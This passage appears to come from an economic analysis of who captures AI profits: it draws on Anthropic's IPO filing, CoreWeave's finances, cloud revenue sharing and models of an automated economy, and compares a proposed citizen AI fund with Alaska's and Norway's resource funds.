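Developers' bargaining power looked weaker a few months later. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its multi-year deals. If that compute had cost 12% less, the company would have avoided its operating loss. A $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss.

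Anthropic was charging less for its models just as it was paying more for some of its compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports from the filing that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. The company's operating margin before share-based pay and the donation charge fell from 19% to a still decent 15%.

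Long contracts protect Anthropic from high short-term prices but expose it to falling demand, and most of its large customers are free to leave. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, more than thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it owes at least $276 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity, though it pays only as they deliver it.

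Hosting companies used the shortage to raise their prices. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that prices for its newest chips were "setting new highs" and older chips were renting at prices last seen years ago (Fortune, 2026). SpaceX may have done even better. Azhar calculates that its contract with Anthropic alone would pay back about $26 billion of capital in 21 months, though this apparently excludes running costs.

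#### Where CoreWeave's money went

CoreWeave sold compute during the same shortage and still lost $709 million. Its operating result improved from a loss of $49 million in the second quarter (CoreWeave, *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand*, 2026) to a profit of $207 million in the third. But its interest costs rose by $206 million over the same period, so lenders received the equivalent of four-fifths of the improvement.

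A public fund could avoid interest by using its own money, but it would then need to earn a return on that money. CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, and its operating income, at the third-quarter rate, is about $830 million a year. If a fund had put up the $46.9 billion in place of the lenders, it would currently earn about 1.8% a year, less than a government could get from a savings account. The return would be even lower if the fund also had to replace the shareholders' money. Returns should rise as unfinished data centres open, and CoreWeave has $132.5 billion of contracted future revenue.

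The claim that developers do better than hardware owners is partly right. Anthropic did better than CoreWeave, at least before the unusual items in its accounts, but both fell far short of Nvidia's profit. SpaceX's contract also suggests that a host with spare capacity at the right moment can take a large share of the rent from a developer.

#### What open-weight models do to the margin

Competition from open-weight models, which any hosting company can download and run, limits what a developer can charge for a closed one. Suppose a job needs $4 of chip time and a company offers to do it with an open-weight model for $5. A closed model does the job better, and the improvement is worth $3 to the customer. The closed model's developer can charge up to $8, which leaves $4 after paying for the chips. If a better open-weight model next year reduces the closed model's advantage to $1, the developer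 can charge at most $6, which leaves $2.

The hosting company receives its $4 in both years. Azhar cites this as a reason to own hosting companies, since they can rent chips to OpenAI or directly to users of open-weight models. But the argument works only while chips are scarce. If several hosting companies have idle chips, they will undercut each other and the $4 will fall too.

Azhar doesn't expect open-weight models to drive the closed developers out of business. He compares AI to databases, where paid and free software each account for about half of use, even though the free products are often technically good enough. Many companies pay because they want support and someone to hold responsible. The businesses that have moved most of their AI work to open-weight models, such as Shopify and Airbnb, have unusually good engineers. A hospital group or a car-rental company would find the switch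 harder. This argument is reasonable for the next few years, but it depends on buyers remaining slow and cautious, and that isn't a safe assumption for a fund meant to pay forever.

Anthropic's shareholders may also wait a long time for a dividend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the filing, has a section titled "There Will Be No Dividends". Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects. A citizen fund might support this balancing, though it could reduce profit.

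### How developers and cloud companies divide the income

A developer can rent chips from a cloud company and sell its model directly, or it can let the cloud company sell the model for it. Under Amazon's Bedrock arrangement with Anthropic, a business chooses Claude from Amazon's list of models and pays through its ordinary Amazon bill. Anthropic is legally the seller. Amazon runs the model on its own machines and receives a fee for the infrastructure plus a share of the revenue. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues understand that the infrastructure fee is fixed and that further contract terms apply when sales pass certain levels.

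Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon's and Google's platforms, and Reuters calculated that the two companies kept about 16 cents of each dollar, according to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese news report. An example shows how such a contract divides the money. Suppose a cloud company charges $12 million a year for a megawatt of capacity, which is within the range of the five-year contracts described earlier, and also takes 16% of sales:

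| Sales per megawatt | Cloud company receives | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| $13 million | $14.1 million | −$1.1 million |
| $26 million | $16.2 million | $9.8 million |
| $52 million | $20.3 million | $31.7 million |

If sales double from $26 million to $52 million, the developer gets 84% of the increase. If they halve instead, the developer bears 84% of the decrease and loses money. The fixed fee makes the developer's shares the riskier asset, and the cloud company's 16% share gives it some of the gain if the model succeeds.

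The real contract gives Amazon more risk than this. With a standard five-year rental, the customer has to pay whether or not it uses the chips, but Bedrock's revenue isn't guaranteed. In return, Amazon can earn much more. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's sales through Bedrock were about $26 million per megawatt in the first quarter of 2026, and that Amazon's operating margin on the service was about 55%. CoreWeave's operating margin was 6% two quarters later.

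A citizen fund that owned chips would look more like CoreWeave than Amazon. It would have no business customers already paying it every month, so a developer would have no reason to give it a share of sales. The fund could perhaps negotiate a share by accepting a lower fixed rent, but then the dividend would depend on how well that developer's models sold.

These contracts also make revenue harder to compare. When a customer spends $1 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic reports the full $1 as revenue and records Amazon's share as a sales and marketing cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions. If Anthropic reported only the 84 cents it keeps, its profit would be the same in dollars but a larger percentage of revenue. A tax on gross receipts would treat the two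 methods differently.

The amounts are growing quickly. Cloud platforms supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). If the platforms still took 16% of that, they received about $1.25 billion. Anthropic's operating loss for the period was $693 million, so it would have made an operating profit without that payment.

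Amazon and Google also own part of Anthropic, the developer they supply. *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives their expected stakes after the IPO. If Anthropic negotiates a cheaper contract with Amazon, Amazon's shareholders lose income but recover about 15% of it through the stake. A fund that owned 10% of Amazon would indirectly own about 1.5% of Anthropic, so holding shares in both Amazon and Anthropic spreads risk less than it seems to.

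The suppliers also lend money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that cover rent on Anthropic's chips. The interest compounds instead of being due in cash, so at 9%, each dollar of rent becomes a debt of about $1.54 after five years if Anthropic repays nothing. In effect, Anthropic has already committed some of its future profit to those who finance its hardware.

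### Why the profit may end up with users

The economist David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986) offers a theory of who profits from a new technology. One of its examples is EMI, a British music and electronics company that developed the CT scanner, which builds detailed images of the body from X-rays. The scanner's inventor, Godfrey Hounsfield, shared a Nobel prize, but EMI lost its lead within six years of starting US sales in 1973 and left the business within eight. Hospitals also needed training, servicing and support, which companies such as General Electric were already organised to provide.

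Teece called these complementary assets, meaning whatever a customer needs alongside the invention to get any use from it. He argued that if rivals can't easily copy the invention, the inventor can buy the complementary assets from others and keep most of the profit. If copying is easy, the profit goes to whoever owns complementary assets that are scarce. If those assets are easy to find too, competition passes the gain to customers.

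Models seem fairly easy to copy, at least after a delay, because developers can imitate one another's methods and distil one another's models. Under Teece's theory, this favours the owners of powered data centres, chips and sales networks. Amazon's 16 cents fits this well, because Amazon already has the customers for Anthropic's invention. The theory also explains why developers are moving into neighbouring layers. Anthropic now buys some of its own chips and sells AI tools for particular professions, so that it owns more of the assets a copycat would lack.

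But a complementary asset can stop being scarce. Companies can build data centres, and other designers can compete with Nvidia. If scarcity ends in every layer, the people and businesses that use AI will benefit most.

In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the value society got from their innovations. He estimated that they kept about 7% at first, and that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as rivals caught up.

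For example, an innovation that saves users $100 a year would earn its inventor about $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and less than $1 in the tenth. Users would keep saving money after that. If AI were worth $1 trillion to society and innovators kept 2.2%, their profit would be $22 billion, and a fund with a half stake would own $11 billion of it.

AI may turn out differently, because Nordhaus calculated an average across a whole economy, and a few companies that control something rivals can't copy could keep far more. Nvidia made three times that $22 billion in a single quarter. His estimate also covers only the unusual profit from innovation, and investors would still receive an ordinary return on their capital. Still, it is a reason not to forecast dividends as a percentage of AI's total benefit to the economy, since most of that benefit might never become anyone's profit.

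Current business spending on AI is consistent with large gains to users. Azhar cites data from Ramp, a payments company, in which the median American business spends $11 per employee per month on AI. If that saves each employee one hour a month, worth $40 to the employer, the employer keeps $29 and the AI industry shares the other $11. Citizens would benefit through cheaper services or higher wages, but unevenly, and people without jobs might gain little.

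### Signs that profit is moving

A fund's managers could follow a few figures from company accounts:

| Figure | Latest value | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's net profit per dollar of revenue | 56 cents | A fall means that new buyers of chips are paying less of their future income to the designer |
| CoreWeave's interest costs compared with its operating income | About four times as large | If operating income overtakes interest, shareholders in hosting companies are starting to keep some of the rent |
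| Anthropic's compute costs per dollar of revenue | 48 cents in the second quarter | A fall, without price cuts, means that the developer is keeping more |
| Cloud companies' share of sales they handle | About 16 cents per dollar in 2025 | A rise means that access to customers is worth more than before |
| Anthropic's revenue lost to price cuts and discounts | $600 million between two quarters | Larger cuts mean that money is moving to applications or users |

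A developer's reported compute costs could fall without it becoming more profitable. Chips and other equipment make up about 80% of the cost of a data centre, and Anthropic spent only $482 million on capital equipment in the first half of 2026. If it starts buying chips instead of renting them, its compute costs could fall for a while because its accounts would spread the purchase over several years. A fund would need to check its cash spending as well.

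Profit that moves to applications will be harder to find, because many applications are made by small private companies or are products inside larger ones. One clue would be that an application company switches to a cheaper model without cutting its own price. If it does cut the price, the saving goes to its customers, such as a law firm that uses AI to review contracts. If the law firm then charges its clients less, the saving goes to them.

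## Test the stake against a future in which AI does most work

The case for a citizen stake gets stronger if AI does most of the work. Wages would then make up a small part of national income, and people who owned nothing would have little other income. Nobody has observed such an economy, so economists use models to work out what particular assumptions would imply. The results below are not forecasts, and some contradict each other.

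### Why compute could earn almost all income

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) makes the boldest claim for compute. Restrepo, a Yale economist who has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. This includes physical work, because computers can control machines. He also assumes that the world's compute keeps growing without limit.

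Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work also grows forever or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. He calls the rest supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests that hospitality, literature and academic economics may belong in this group.

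In the long run, AI takes on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people kept one bottleneck job, such as maintaining the power grid, while AI did everything else. As compute grew, the economy would produce more and more of everything except grid maintenance, which would become so valuable that somebody would use compute to do it. People might keep some supplementary jobs, but only those that pay too little to be worth automating.

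Once AI can do a job, nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to replace them with compute. If an hour of bookkeeping takes ten chip-hours and a chip rents for $2 an hour, a bookkeeper can earn at most $20 an hour. The wage doesn't fall to zero, because the compute has other valuable uses, but it stops rising with the size of the economy. If all work is a bottleneck, the long-run result is:

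**output = A × (Q + H)**

Q is the total amount of compute, H is the amount it would take to replace every worker, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Compute earns A × Q and workers earn A × H.

Suppose it would take 100 units of compute to replace every worker. When the economy has 100 units, workers and compute each earn half of all income. With 900 units, compute earns 90%, and with 9,900 it earns 99%. Total wages are the same in all three cases, although output is 50 times as high in the last as in the first.

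Reaching that future could take a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second and that the world's computing capacity is about 10^21. Matching eight billion brains would take 80,000 to eight million times that capacity. Even if capacity kept tripling every year, which it probably can't, compute would need 10 to 15 years to earn half of all income on this measure. But the brain may be a poor guide to how much computation a job requires. If software can do a bookkeeper's job with a thousandth of the computation a brain uses, wages will be lower and compute will reach that share of income sooner.

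In the simplest version of the model, a citizen with a fixed amount of compute eventually earns a steady income of A per unit while the rest of the economy keeps growing. How income reaches that level depends on what limits automation. If the software is ready but compute is scarce, each unit earns more than A at first, and its income falls as capacity grows. If the software isn't ready, income per unit can jump each time AI becomes able to do another job.

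An owner does best if AI also does scientific research, because new technology then makes each unit of compute more productive. Restrepo uses β to measure how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If β is 2 and compute grows by 10% a year, output grows by 15% a year, and a unit of compute earns about 5% more each year.

Restrepo notes that governments could redistribute this income as a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and distribute its returns. But unlike land, compute wears out and someone has to pay to build it.

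Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as in an economy without AGI, since some of them could always set up a zone without it and produce what they used to. But they would have to outbid the AI economy for the land and energy they needed. In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would gain compared with today's partly automated economy. They also warn that the owners of AI could become powerful enough to pay workers less than they contribute. Citizens would then need income from capital even more, but the same owners might be able to block a citizen stake.

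### A large share of income can come with an ordinary return

Even if compute earned 99% of all income, a fund that invested in it could do badly. Its return depends on how much compute there is to share the income:

**return = compute's income ÷ value of all compute**

Here is an example with made-up figures, in which compute's income is what remains after running costs and economic depreciation:

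| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 300 |
| Compute's income | 10 | 240 |
| Compute's share of national income | 10% | 80% |
| Value of all compute | 50 | 3,000 |
| Return on compute | 20% | 8% |

Somebody with $1,000 invested in compute earns $200 a year at first and $80 later, even though compute's share of national income has risen eightfold. Restrepo's model can't show what the return would be, because he assumes the growth of compute and leaves out the cost of building it. Thompson and colleagues call this an important gap, and point out that if compute is too expensive for the work it replaces, companies might stop adding it long before it earns most national income.

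If new companies are free to enter, a return well above what investors can get elsewhere won't last. More companies build data centres, and the rental price of compute usually falls. In Restrepo's long run the price doesn't have to fall, because another unit of compute always adds the same output. But the extra return can still disappear if builders bid up the price of chips and sites, or if savers come to expect a higher return on everything else. An ordinary return in that economy might be 15% instead of 5%. That would be very good for a citizens' fund, but it wouldn't be a reason to choose compute over other investments of similar risk.

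Returns on compute can stay unusually high if market power or a shortage of electricity, land or chip factories stops companies from building more. But the extra income goes to whoever owns the scarce resource, as it does today to Nvidia through its margin on chips. A fund that buys chips at the full market price doesn't earn that extra income, because it pays for the scarcity in the price of the chips.

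It is also hard to tell which shortages will last. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) lists land, radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets among the things that could earn lasting rents in an AI economy. It also lists deposits of rare earths, the metals used in much computing hardware, but notes that companies might find more if they invested in exploration.

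Slower progress in chips would delay Restrepo's future, but it would benefit a fund that already owned chips, because they would go out of date more slowly. Thompson and colleagues report that ordinary processors' performance per dollar improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004 but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013, and they expect AI chips to meet the same physical limits. Judging by the 49% yearly improvement measured for 2023 to 2025, AI chips haven't met them yet.

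### What a fund can pay while keeping its share

The fund in the earlier machine example could pay a lasting dividend if it replaced machines as they wore out. In Restrepo's economy, citizens' income from the fund would then stay level while total income grew. They might reasonably want a constant share of the income from compute instead, but the fund would have to save much more to provide it.

Suppose a fund owns compute worth F and earns a return r after running costs and depreciation. At the end of the year it has F × (1 + r). Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, use the same accounting for a proposed public automation fund, with extra terms for new contributions. Meanwhile, the total value of compute grows at a rate g, so the fund needs F × (1 + g) to keep its share. It can pay out the difference:

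**payout = F(1 + r) − F(1 + g) = (r − g) × F**

The table applies this to a fund with $1,000 of compute and a return of 8% after inflation:

| | Total compute grows 3% a year | Total compute grows 25% a year |
|---|---|---|
| First-year payout that keeps the fund's share constant | $50 | −$170 |
| Share after ten years if the fund pays out all its income | 74% of the original | 11% of the original |
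| Share after ten years if it pays out nothing | 161% of the original | 23% of the original |

When r is above g, the fund can pay $50 in the first year and 3% more each year after that. When r is below g, the fund's share shrinks even if it reinvests everything. To maintain the share, citizens would have to put in $170 in the first year and 25% more each year after that, and they would receive no dividends.

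The fund in the right-hand column could still pay $80 a year indefinitely without losing purchasing power. This would be a lasting dividend in Hicks's sense, and it might be enough for someone who mainly wants help with the rent. But it wouldn't replace wages as the way most people share in economic growth.

The same equation applies to all owners of compute taken together. The value of their holdings can grow faster than their return only if they put in more money than they take out. The AI industry is doing this now, but it can't continue once compute earns nearly all income, because there would be hardly any other income to put in. So g should eventually drop to r or below, and a fund that still had a large share by then could pay large dividends. Keeping that share through the build-up would be difficult. Ten years of 25% growth would reduce it by more than three-quarters, even if the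 fund paid no dividends in that time.

### Hardware or software?

Restrepo's model has no separate owner of AI software who could charge for it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) separates software from hardware and finds that software's share of income tends to zero.

In their model, production needs physical capital and instructions, and more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of the other. Physical capital includes buildings and ordinary machines as well as chips and robots. The instructions come from people or from AI software. Growiec and colleagues assume that AI software grows faster than human mental work, that people save enough to keep adding physical capital, and that each input earns roughly what it contributes. They then consider three cases:

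| Case | Assumption | Physical capital's long-run share | Human work's long-run share | AI software's long-run share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | People have to direct all mental work | Settles at a constant level | The rest | Tends to 0 |
| Partial automation | AI does some essential tasks alone, but others still need people | Settles at a constant level | The rest | Tends to 0 |
| Full automation | AI can do every essential task alone | Tends to 100% | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |

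Under partial automation, some essential tasks still need people, so human work is the scarce input and keeps a large part of income. Workers crowd into those tasks, and better software elsewhere makes their work more valuable. Under full automation, hardware is the scarce input. Developers can copy software at almost no cost, but somebody has to build every chip and robot that runs it, so customers compete for the hardware.

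If this is right, the share of national income going to a fund that owned only model developers would shrink in all three cases, though software's share might rise sharply for a time first. A fund that owned hardware would do best under full automation. It would need to own more than AI chips, because hardware's share, which tends to 100%, also includes robots, factories and everything else physical. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave markets and people's preferences unspecified, so their result describes shares of income and can't show what a dollar invested in hardware would earn.

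*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) makes nearly the opposite assumption. Anyone can rent similar chips, so competition removes the excess return on hardware, while the owner of a leading model can keep charging well above cost. Wossnig also assumes the size of this markup rather than deriving it from the simulation, setting it at a quarter of the value that AI and people add in mental work, or about 13% of national output.

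In the simulation, ordinary domestic capital earns a return slightly below zero once the economy has automated, even though machines do most of the work. This is partly because companies in the simulation invest whatever people save, whether or not the investment is profitable. Real investors would stop building before returns fell that low. Still, the result is an extreme example of how capital can earn a large share of income and leave its owners with almost nothing after depreciation.

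The disagreement is mainly about whether rivals can copy the best software, which also determines who profits in Teece's theory. Growiec and colleagues' result applies if they can, while Wossnig's applies if they can't. When Wossnig raised competition between developers, the rent disappeared. Since nobody knows which of these conditions will hold, both papers support owning a broad set of assets more than owning compute alone.

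### Saving the money or paying it out

Wossnig also compared building up public wealth with paying citizens immediately. The simulation has 2,000 households, runs for 600 periods and represents a country like Britain, whose AI belongs to foreign companies. These companies collect their rent as licence fees and use it to buy British assets.

| | No tax on AI | 10% levy on AI income, which the government keeps | 30% tax on licence fees, paid out to citizens |
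|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, as a share of output | 0% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Government's net worth, compared with yearly output | 0.9 times | 2.8 times | 0.9 times |
| Wealth inequality (Gini index) | 0.544 | 0.535 | 0.506 |
| Share of capital owned abroad | 69% | 51% | 40% |

The Gini index is 0 when everyone has the same wealth and 1 when one person has all of it. When the government kept the money, its net worth tripled, but inequality among households hardly changed. Paying the money out reduced inequality more but left the government no richer.

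The payments also seem to have kept more capital in domestic hands, which is surprising because a public fund is meant to do that. This is probably because the two taxes fall on different income. The 10% levy takes only about 1.3% of output from the foreign owners' licence fees and collects the rest from other AI income. The 30% tax takes its full 4% of output from the fees, which leaves foreign owners less money to buy British assets.

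A fair comparison between saving tax revenue in a fund and paying it out immediately would use the same tax for both. Wossnig made this comparison in a simpler version of the model and found that the choice barely mattered, but the tax there raised less than 1% of output. The larger experiment therefore can't show that immediate payments are better than a fund.

Wossnig simulated a citizens' wealth fund in a country that also promised a universal income, financed by a 15% income tax. The government's debt reached about 420 times yearly output, measured per person, which is far more than any real government could borrow. The debt grew because the government spent more than it received every year and the interest compounded. Owning productive assets didn't prevent this, because the government had promised more than those assets and its taxes could pay for.

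### Ownership now or taxes later

A government could also leave AI in private hands and tax its owners later. Korinek and Lockwood see several advantages in spreading ownership early, the most persuasive being that the shares act as insurance. If AI stalls, a fund's shares pay modestly, but people keep their wages and the government keeps the tax revenue from those wages. If AI replaces workers, that revenue falls just as the shares are likely to pay more.

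Spreading ownership can also avoid some of the harm that taxes do to investment. A yearly tax on the ordinary return from data centres makes new ones less attractive to build, whereas a fund that buys shares at the market price does not reduce what builders earn from new ones. A surprise one-time tax on existing capital would not reduce future returns either, but Korinek and Lockwood consider it impractical because it resembles expropriation and investors would worry about another such tax. Making companies hand over shares could raise the same worry.

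But as long as people do most of the consuming, Korinek and Lockwood would raise most revenue from consumption taxes. A consumption tax with a constant rate reaches wealth when its owners spend it, without discouraging them from saving. Korinek and Lockwood see public shareholdings as a useful addition, especially if evasion or administrative costs limit consumption taxes. They also say governments could tax economic rents heavily without discouraging investment, if officials could identify those rents.

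The argument for public shareholdings is also less rigorous than the rest of the paper. Korinek and Lockwood derive their tax results mathematically, but they don't compare a citizens' fund with a consumption tax in the same way. In their model, government-owned capital earns the same return as private capital. A fund that bought shares at the market price would give citizens insurance, but no windfall on average.

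Consumption taxes stop working well if AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, reinvest nearly everything they earn. Governments would then have to tax capital itself. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing capital to harvesting from a growing tree, where taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest case, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

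Suppose AI capital worth $1,000 would grow to $1,200 in a year. A 4% tax on the $1,200 raises $48 and leaves $1,152, so the capital and the yearly payment both grow by 15.2%. The (r − g) formula gives the same $48, with r at 20% and g at 15.2%. But a small fund has to accept whatever g the rest of the industry produces, while a government that taxes all AI capital partly chooses g through its tax rate.

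The best rate depends heavily on how willing people are to wait. With a more realistic assumption about their patience, Korinek and Lockwood get a rate of about 11%. The first payment would then be about $127, and later payments would grow by only about 7% a year.

A government that waits to tax doesn't need to guess today which companies will earn the money, but it has to be able to collect the tax from owners who may by then control most of the economy. Growiec and colleagues expect these owners to move capital abroad, understate its value and lobby for payments that grow more slowly than their profits. They think direct ownership of the capital would protect citizens better, as long as citizens couldn't sell it, because otherwise ownership would soon become concentrated again.

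## Compare the plan with the Alaska and Norway funds

Alaska and Norway have each run a resource fund for decades, meaning a public fund that invests income from oil or another natural resource. Residents share the benefits but own no stake they could sell. Supporters of an AI fund, including Sanders, often cite the two funds as proof that the idea works.

### From Alaska's oil fields to the fund

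Oil companies that lease land from the state of Alaska pay it a royalty, a share of the value of the oil they extract. In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, voters amended the state constitution to put at least 25% of royalties, lease rents and some related payments into a new Alaska Permanent Fund. They had to amend the constitution because it otherwise bans setting aside state revenue for a special purpose. According to the state supreme court's ruling in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017), the amendment had two aims, to save for the future and to prevent wasteful spending.

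The legislature later raised the fund's share of royalties to 50% for leases issued after 1 December 1979, according to the statute on FindLaw, while the share for older leases stayed at the 25% minimum. Most of the other royalties, and the state's oil taxes, go into the state budget. A royalty is what an owner charges for the use of its property, but Andrew Leahey, a tax lawyer who wants a similar fund for AI, describes Alaska's fund as financed by a severance tax, which is a tax on extraction. A government can tax almost any business, but it can collect royalties only on something it owns.

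The fund has two parts, the principal and an earnings reserve. The principal, which includes all the royalty deposits, may go only into income-producing investments, and nobody can spend it without another constitutional amendment. A state corporation invests it in shares, bonds, property and other assets. The income goes into the earnings reserve, which the legislature can spend through the ordinary budget. Lawmakers have also moved some money back into the principal to make up for inflation.

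### Who decides the size of Alaska's dividend

The legislature first planned to pay people according to how long they had lived in Alaska, but the US Supreme Court struck down that plan. Everyone who had lived there for six months then qualified for an equal payment, and the first cheques, for $1,000 each, went out on 14 June 1982, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*.

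For more than thirty years after that, a formula set the amount. The state added up the fund's net income over five years, took 21% of the total, and divided half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year for five years, 21% of the $20 billion total would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, $2.1 billion, would go to residents. With 625,000 recipients, each would get $3,360. Using five years of income smoothed the payments, but a bad year lowered them for five years.

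In 2016 the legislature approved about $1.36 billion for dividends under the formula, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed roughly half of it. One serving and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment let the state pay dividends automatically, without a yearly vote that a governor could veto. The court ruled against them, holding that the amendment protects money going into the fund and that spending the income requires the usual budget vote. The constitution therefore doesn't guarantee Alaskans a dividend, although it protects the fund's principal.

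The legislature has set the dividend in budget negotiations since 2017, and in 2018 the state changed how it takes money out. It now draws 5% of the fund's value each year to pay for both dividends and public services, as Stone (2025) explains. The amounts below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* and later state announcements:

| Year | Dividend | How the state set it |
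|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First equal payment |
| 1984 | $331 | Formula (the lowest so far) |
| 1990 | $953 | Formula |
| 2000 | $1,964 | Formula |
| 2012 | $878 | Formula, with the financial crisis still in the five-year total |
| 2015 | $2,072 | Formula |
| 2016 | $1,022 | Formula, then the governor's veto |
| 2020 | $992 | Budget vote |
| 2021 | $1,114 | Budget vote |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Budget vote (the highest so far) |
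| 2023 | $1,312 | Budget vote |
| 2024 | $1,702 | Budget vote, including $298 of energy relief |
| 2025 | $1,000 | Budget vote |
| 2026 | $1,200 | Budget vote, including $200 of energy relief |

An Alaskan who received every payment from 1982 to 2026 collected about $55,000, an average of $1,223 a year. The dividend has never stopped, but it hasn't kept a steady purchasing power. KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) reports that the 2025 payment was the smallest in the state's history after inflation. (The first $1,000 is a flattering starting point, because the next year's dividend was only $386, which would be a little over $1,200 today.)

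The dividend shrank even though the fund was healthy, because the state now also uses the same money for schools and hospitals. The fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The fund was worth $83 billion, and the 2025 dividends were expected to cost $685 million, about a sixth of a 5% draw. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed dividends of about $3,900 each, which would have cost nearly $2.7 billion and used up more than half of the state's main rainy-day fund.

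The newspaper also notes that lawmakers have tended to approve larger dividends in election years. The dividends in the table fit this pattern from 2022 onwards, but oil prices partly explain it. Mark Sabbatini of the Juneau Independent reports that the extra $200 in 2026 came from oil revenue that rose with the Iran war. Without that $200, the dividend would have been the same as in 2025.

### How Norway saves its oil money

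Norway's Government Pension Fund Global is much larger than Alaska's fund. It was worth 22,014 billion kroner, or roughly $2.4 trillion, on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). Prospect puts the Norwegian fund's assets at more than $390,000 per citizen. Alaska's fund had about $91 billion in July, or around $123,000 per resident.

The Norwegian state taxes oil companies and earns income from its own stakes in oil and gas fields. It records all of this income as going into the fund and then withdraws enough to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget, but it actually transfers only the difference. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* estimated that in 2025 the state would receive 664 billion kroner from petroleum after its own costs and need 488 billion to cover the deficit, leaving 176 billion to invest.

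Norges Bank, the central bank, manages the portfolio for the finance ministry under a law passed by parliament. It invests all of the money outside Norway. Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* reports that 72% of the fund was in shares at the end of June 2026 and 26% in bonds, with the rest in property and renewable energy. It also shows where the fund's value came from since the first deposit in 1996:

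| Source | Billion kroner |
|---|---|
| Deposits, less withdrawals | 5,598 |
| Investment returns | 15,210 |
| Changes in the value of the krone | 1,965 |
| Management fees | −90 |
| Value on 30 June 2026 | 22,683 |

Investment returns account for two-thirds of Norway's fund, nearly three times as much as net deposits. After inflation and costs, the fund has earned 4.5% a year since 1998.

Norway's guideline is that the government should spend, on average over time, no more than the fund's expected return after inflation. The estimate of that return was 4% when the guideline began in 2001, and the government cut it to 3% in the budget for 2018. The finance ministry aims to spend less than 3% of the fund in good and normal years so that it can spend more in a recession. It calculates that spending 2.7% in normal years leads to an average of about 3% over time.

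Under the guideline, spending should also change gradually after a large rise or fall in the fund. In 2025 the fund fell from more than 20,000 billion kroner in February to just under 18,000 billion in April. A strict 3% rule would have cut yearly spending by more than 60 billion kroner at the April value, then restored much of that by the summer. Gradual adjustment is useful because the fund now finances more than a quarter of Norway's budget.

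Norway's government proposed spending 608.4 billion kroner in 2027, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Vil bruke 608,4 mrd. oljekroner neste år* (2026). A budget deal in November added 7.4 billion. The total is about 110,000 kroner ($12,000) per person, but Norway pays its citizens no dividend. The deal's benefits for them include cheaper nursery places, a 499-kroner monthly public transport pass in every county and help with dental bills for people over 75, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026).

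The Iran war gave both governments a windfall. Norway's forecast for petroleum revenue in 2026 rose from about 557 billion kroner to 721 billion, and the government said the extra should go into the fund, according to Offshore Engineer's *Norway O&G Revenue Forecast Jumps 30% for '26* (2026). Saving the extra 164 billion kroner follows Hicks's rule for windfalls, since at 3% a year it would support about 5 billion kroner of extra annual spending indefinitely. Alaska paid part of its windfall directly to residents as the $200 of energy relief, so that part won't earn returns for future spending.

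### Why neither fund depends on oil equipment

Oil runs out, so by Hicks's reasoning, some of the money from selling it is capital. Both funds invest some of that capital in a diversified portfolio and use the returns to pay for dividends or public services. The Norwegian state still owns parts of oil fields, but the income from them goes into the fund, as oil taxes do. If every well ran dry, both funds would receive no more oil money but would keep their existing investments.

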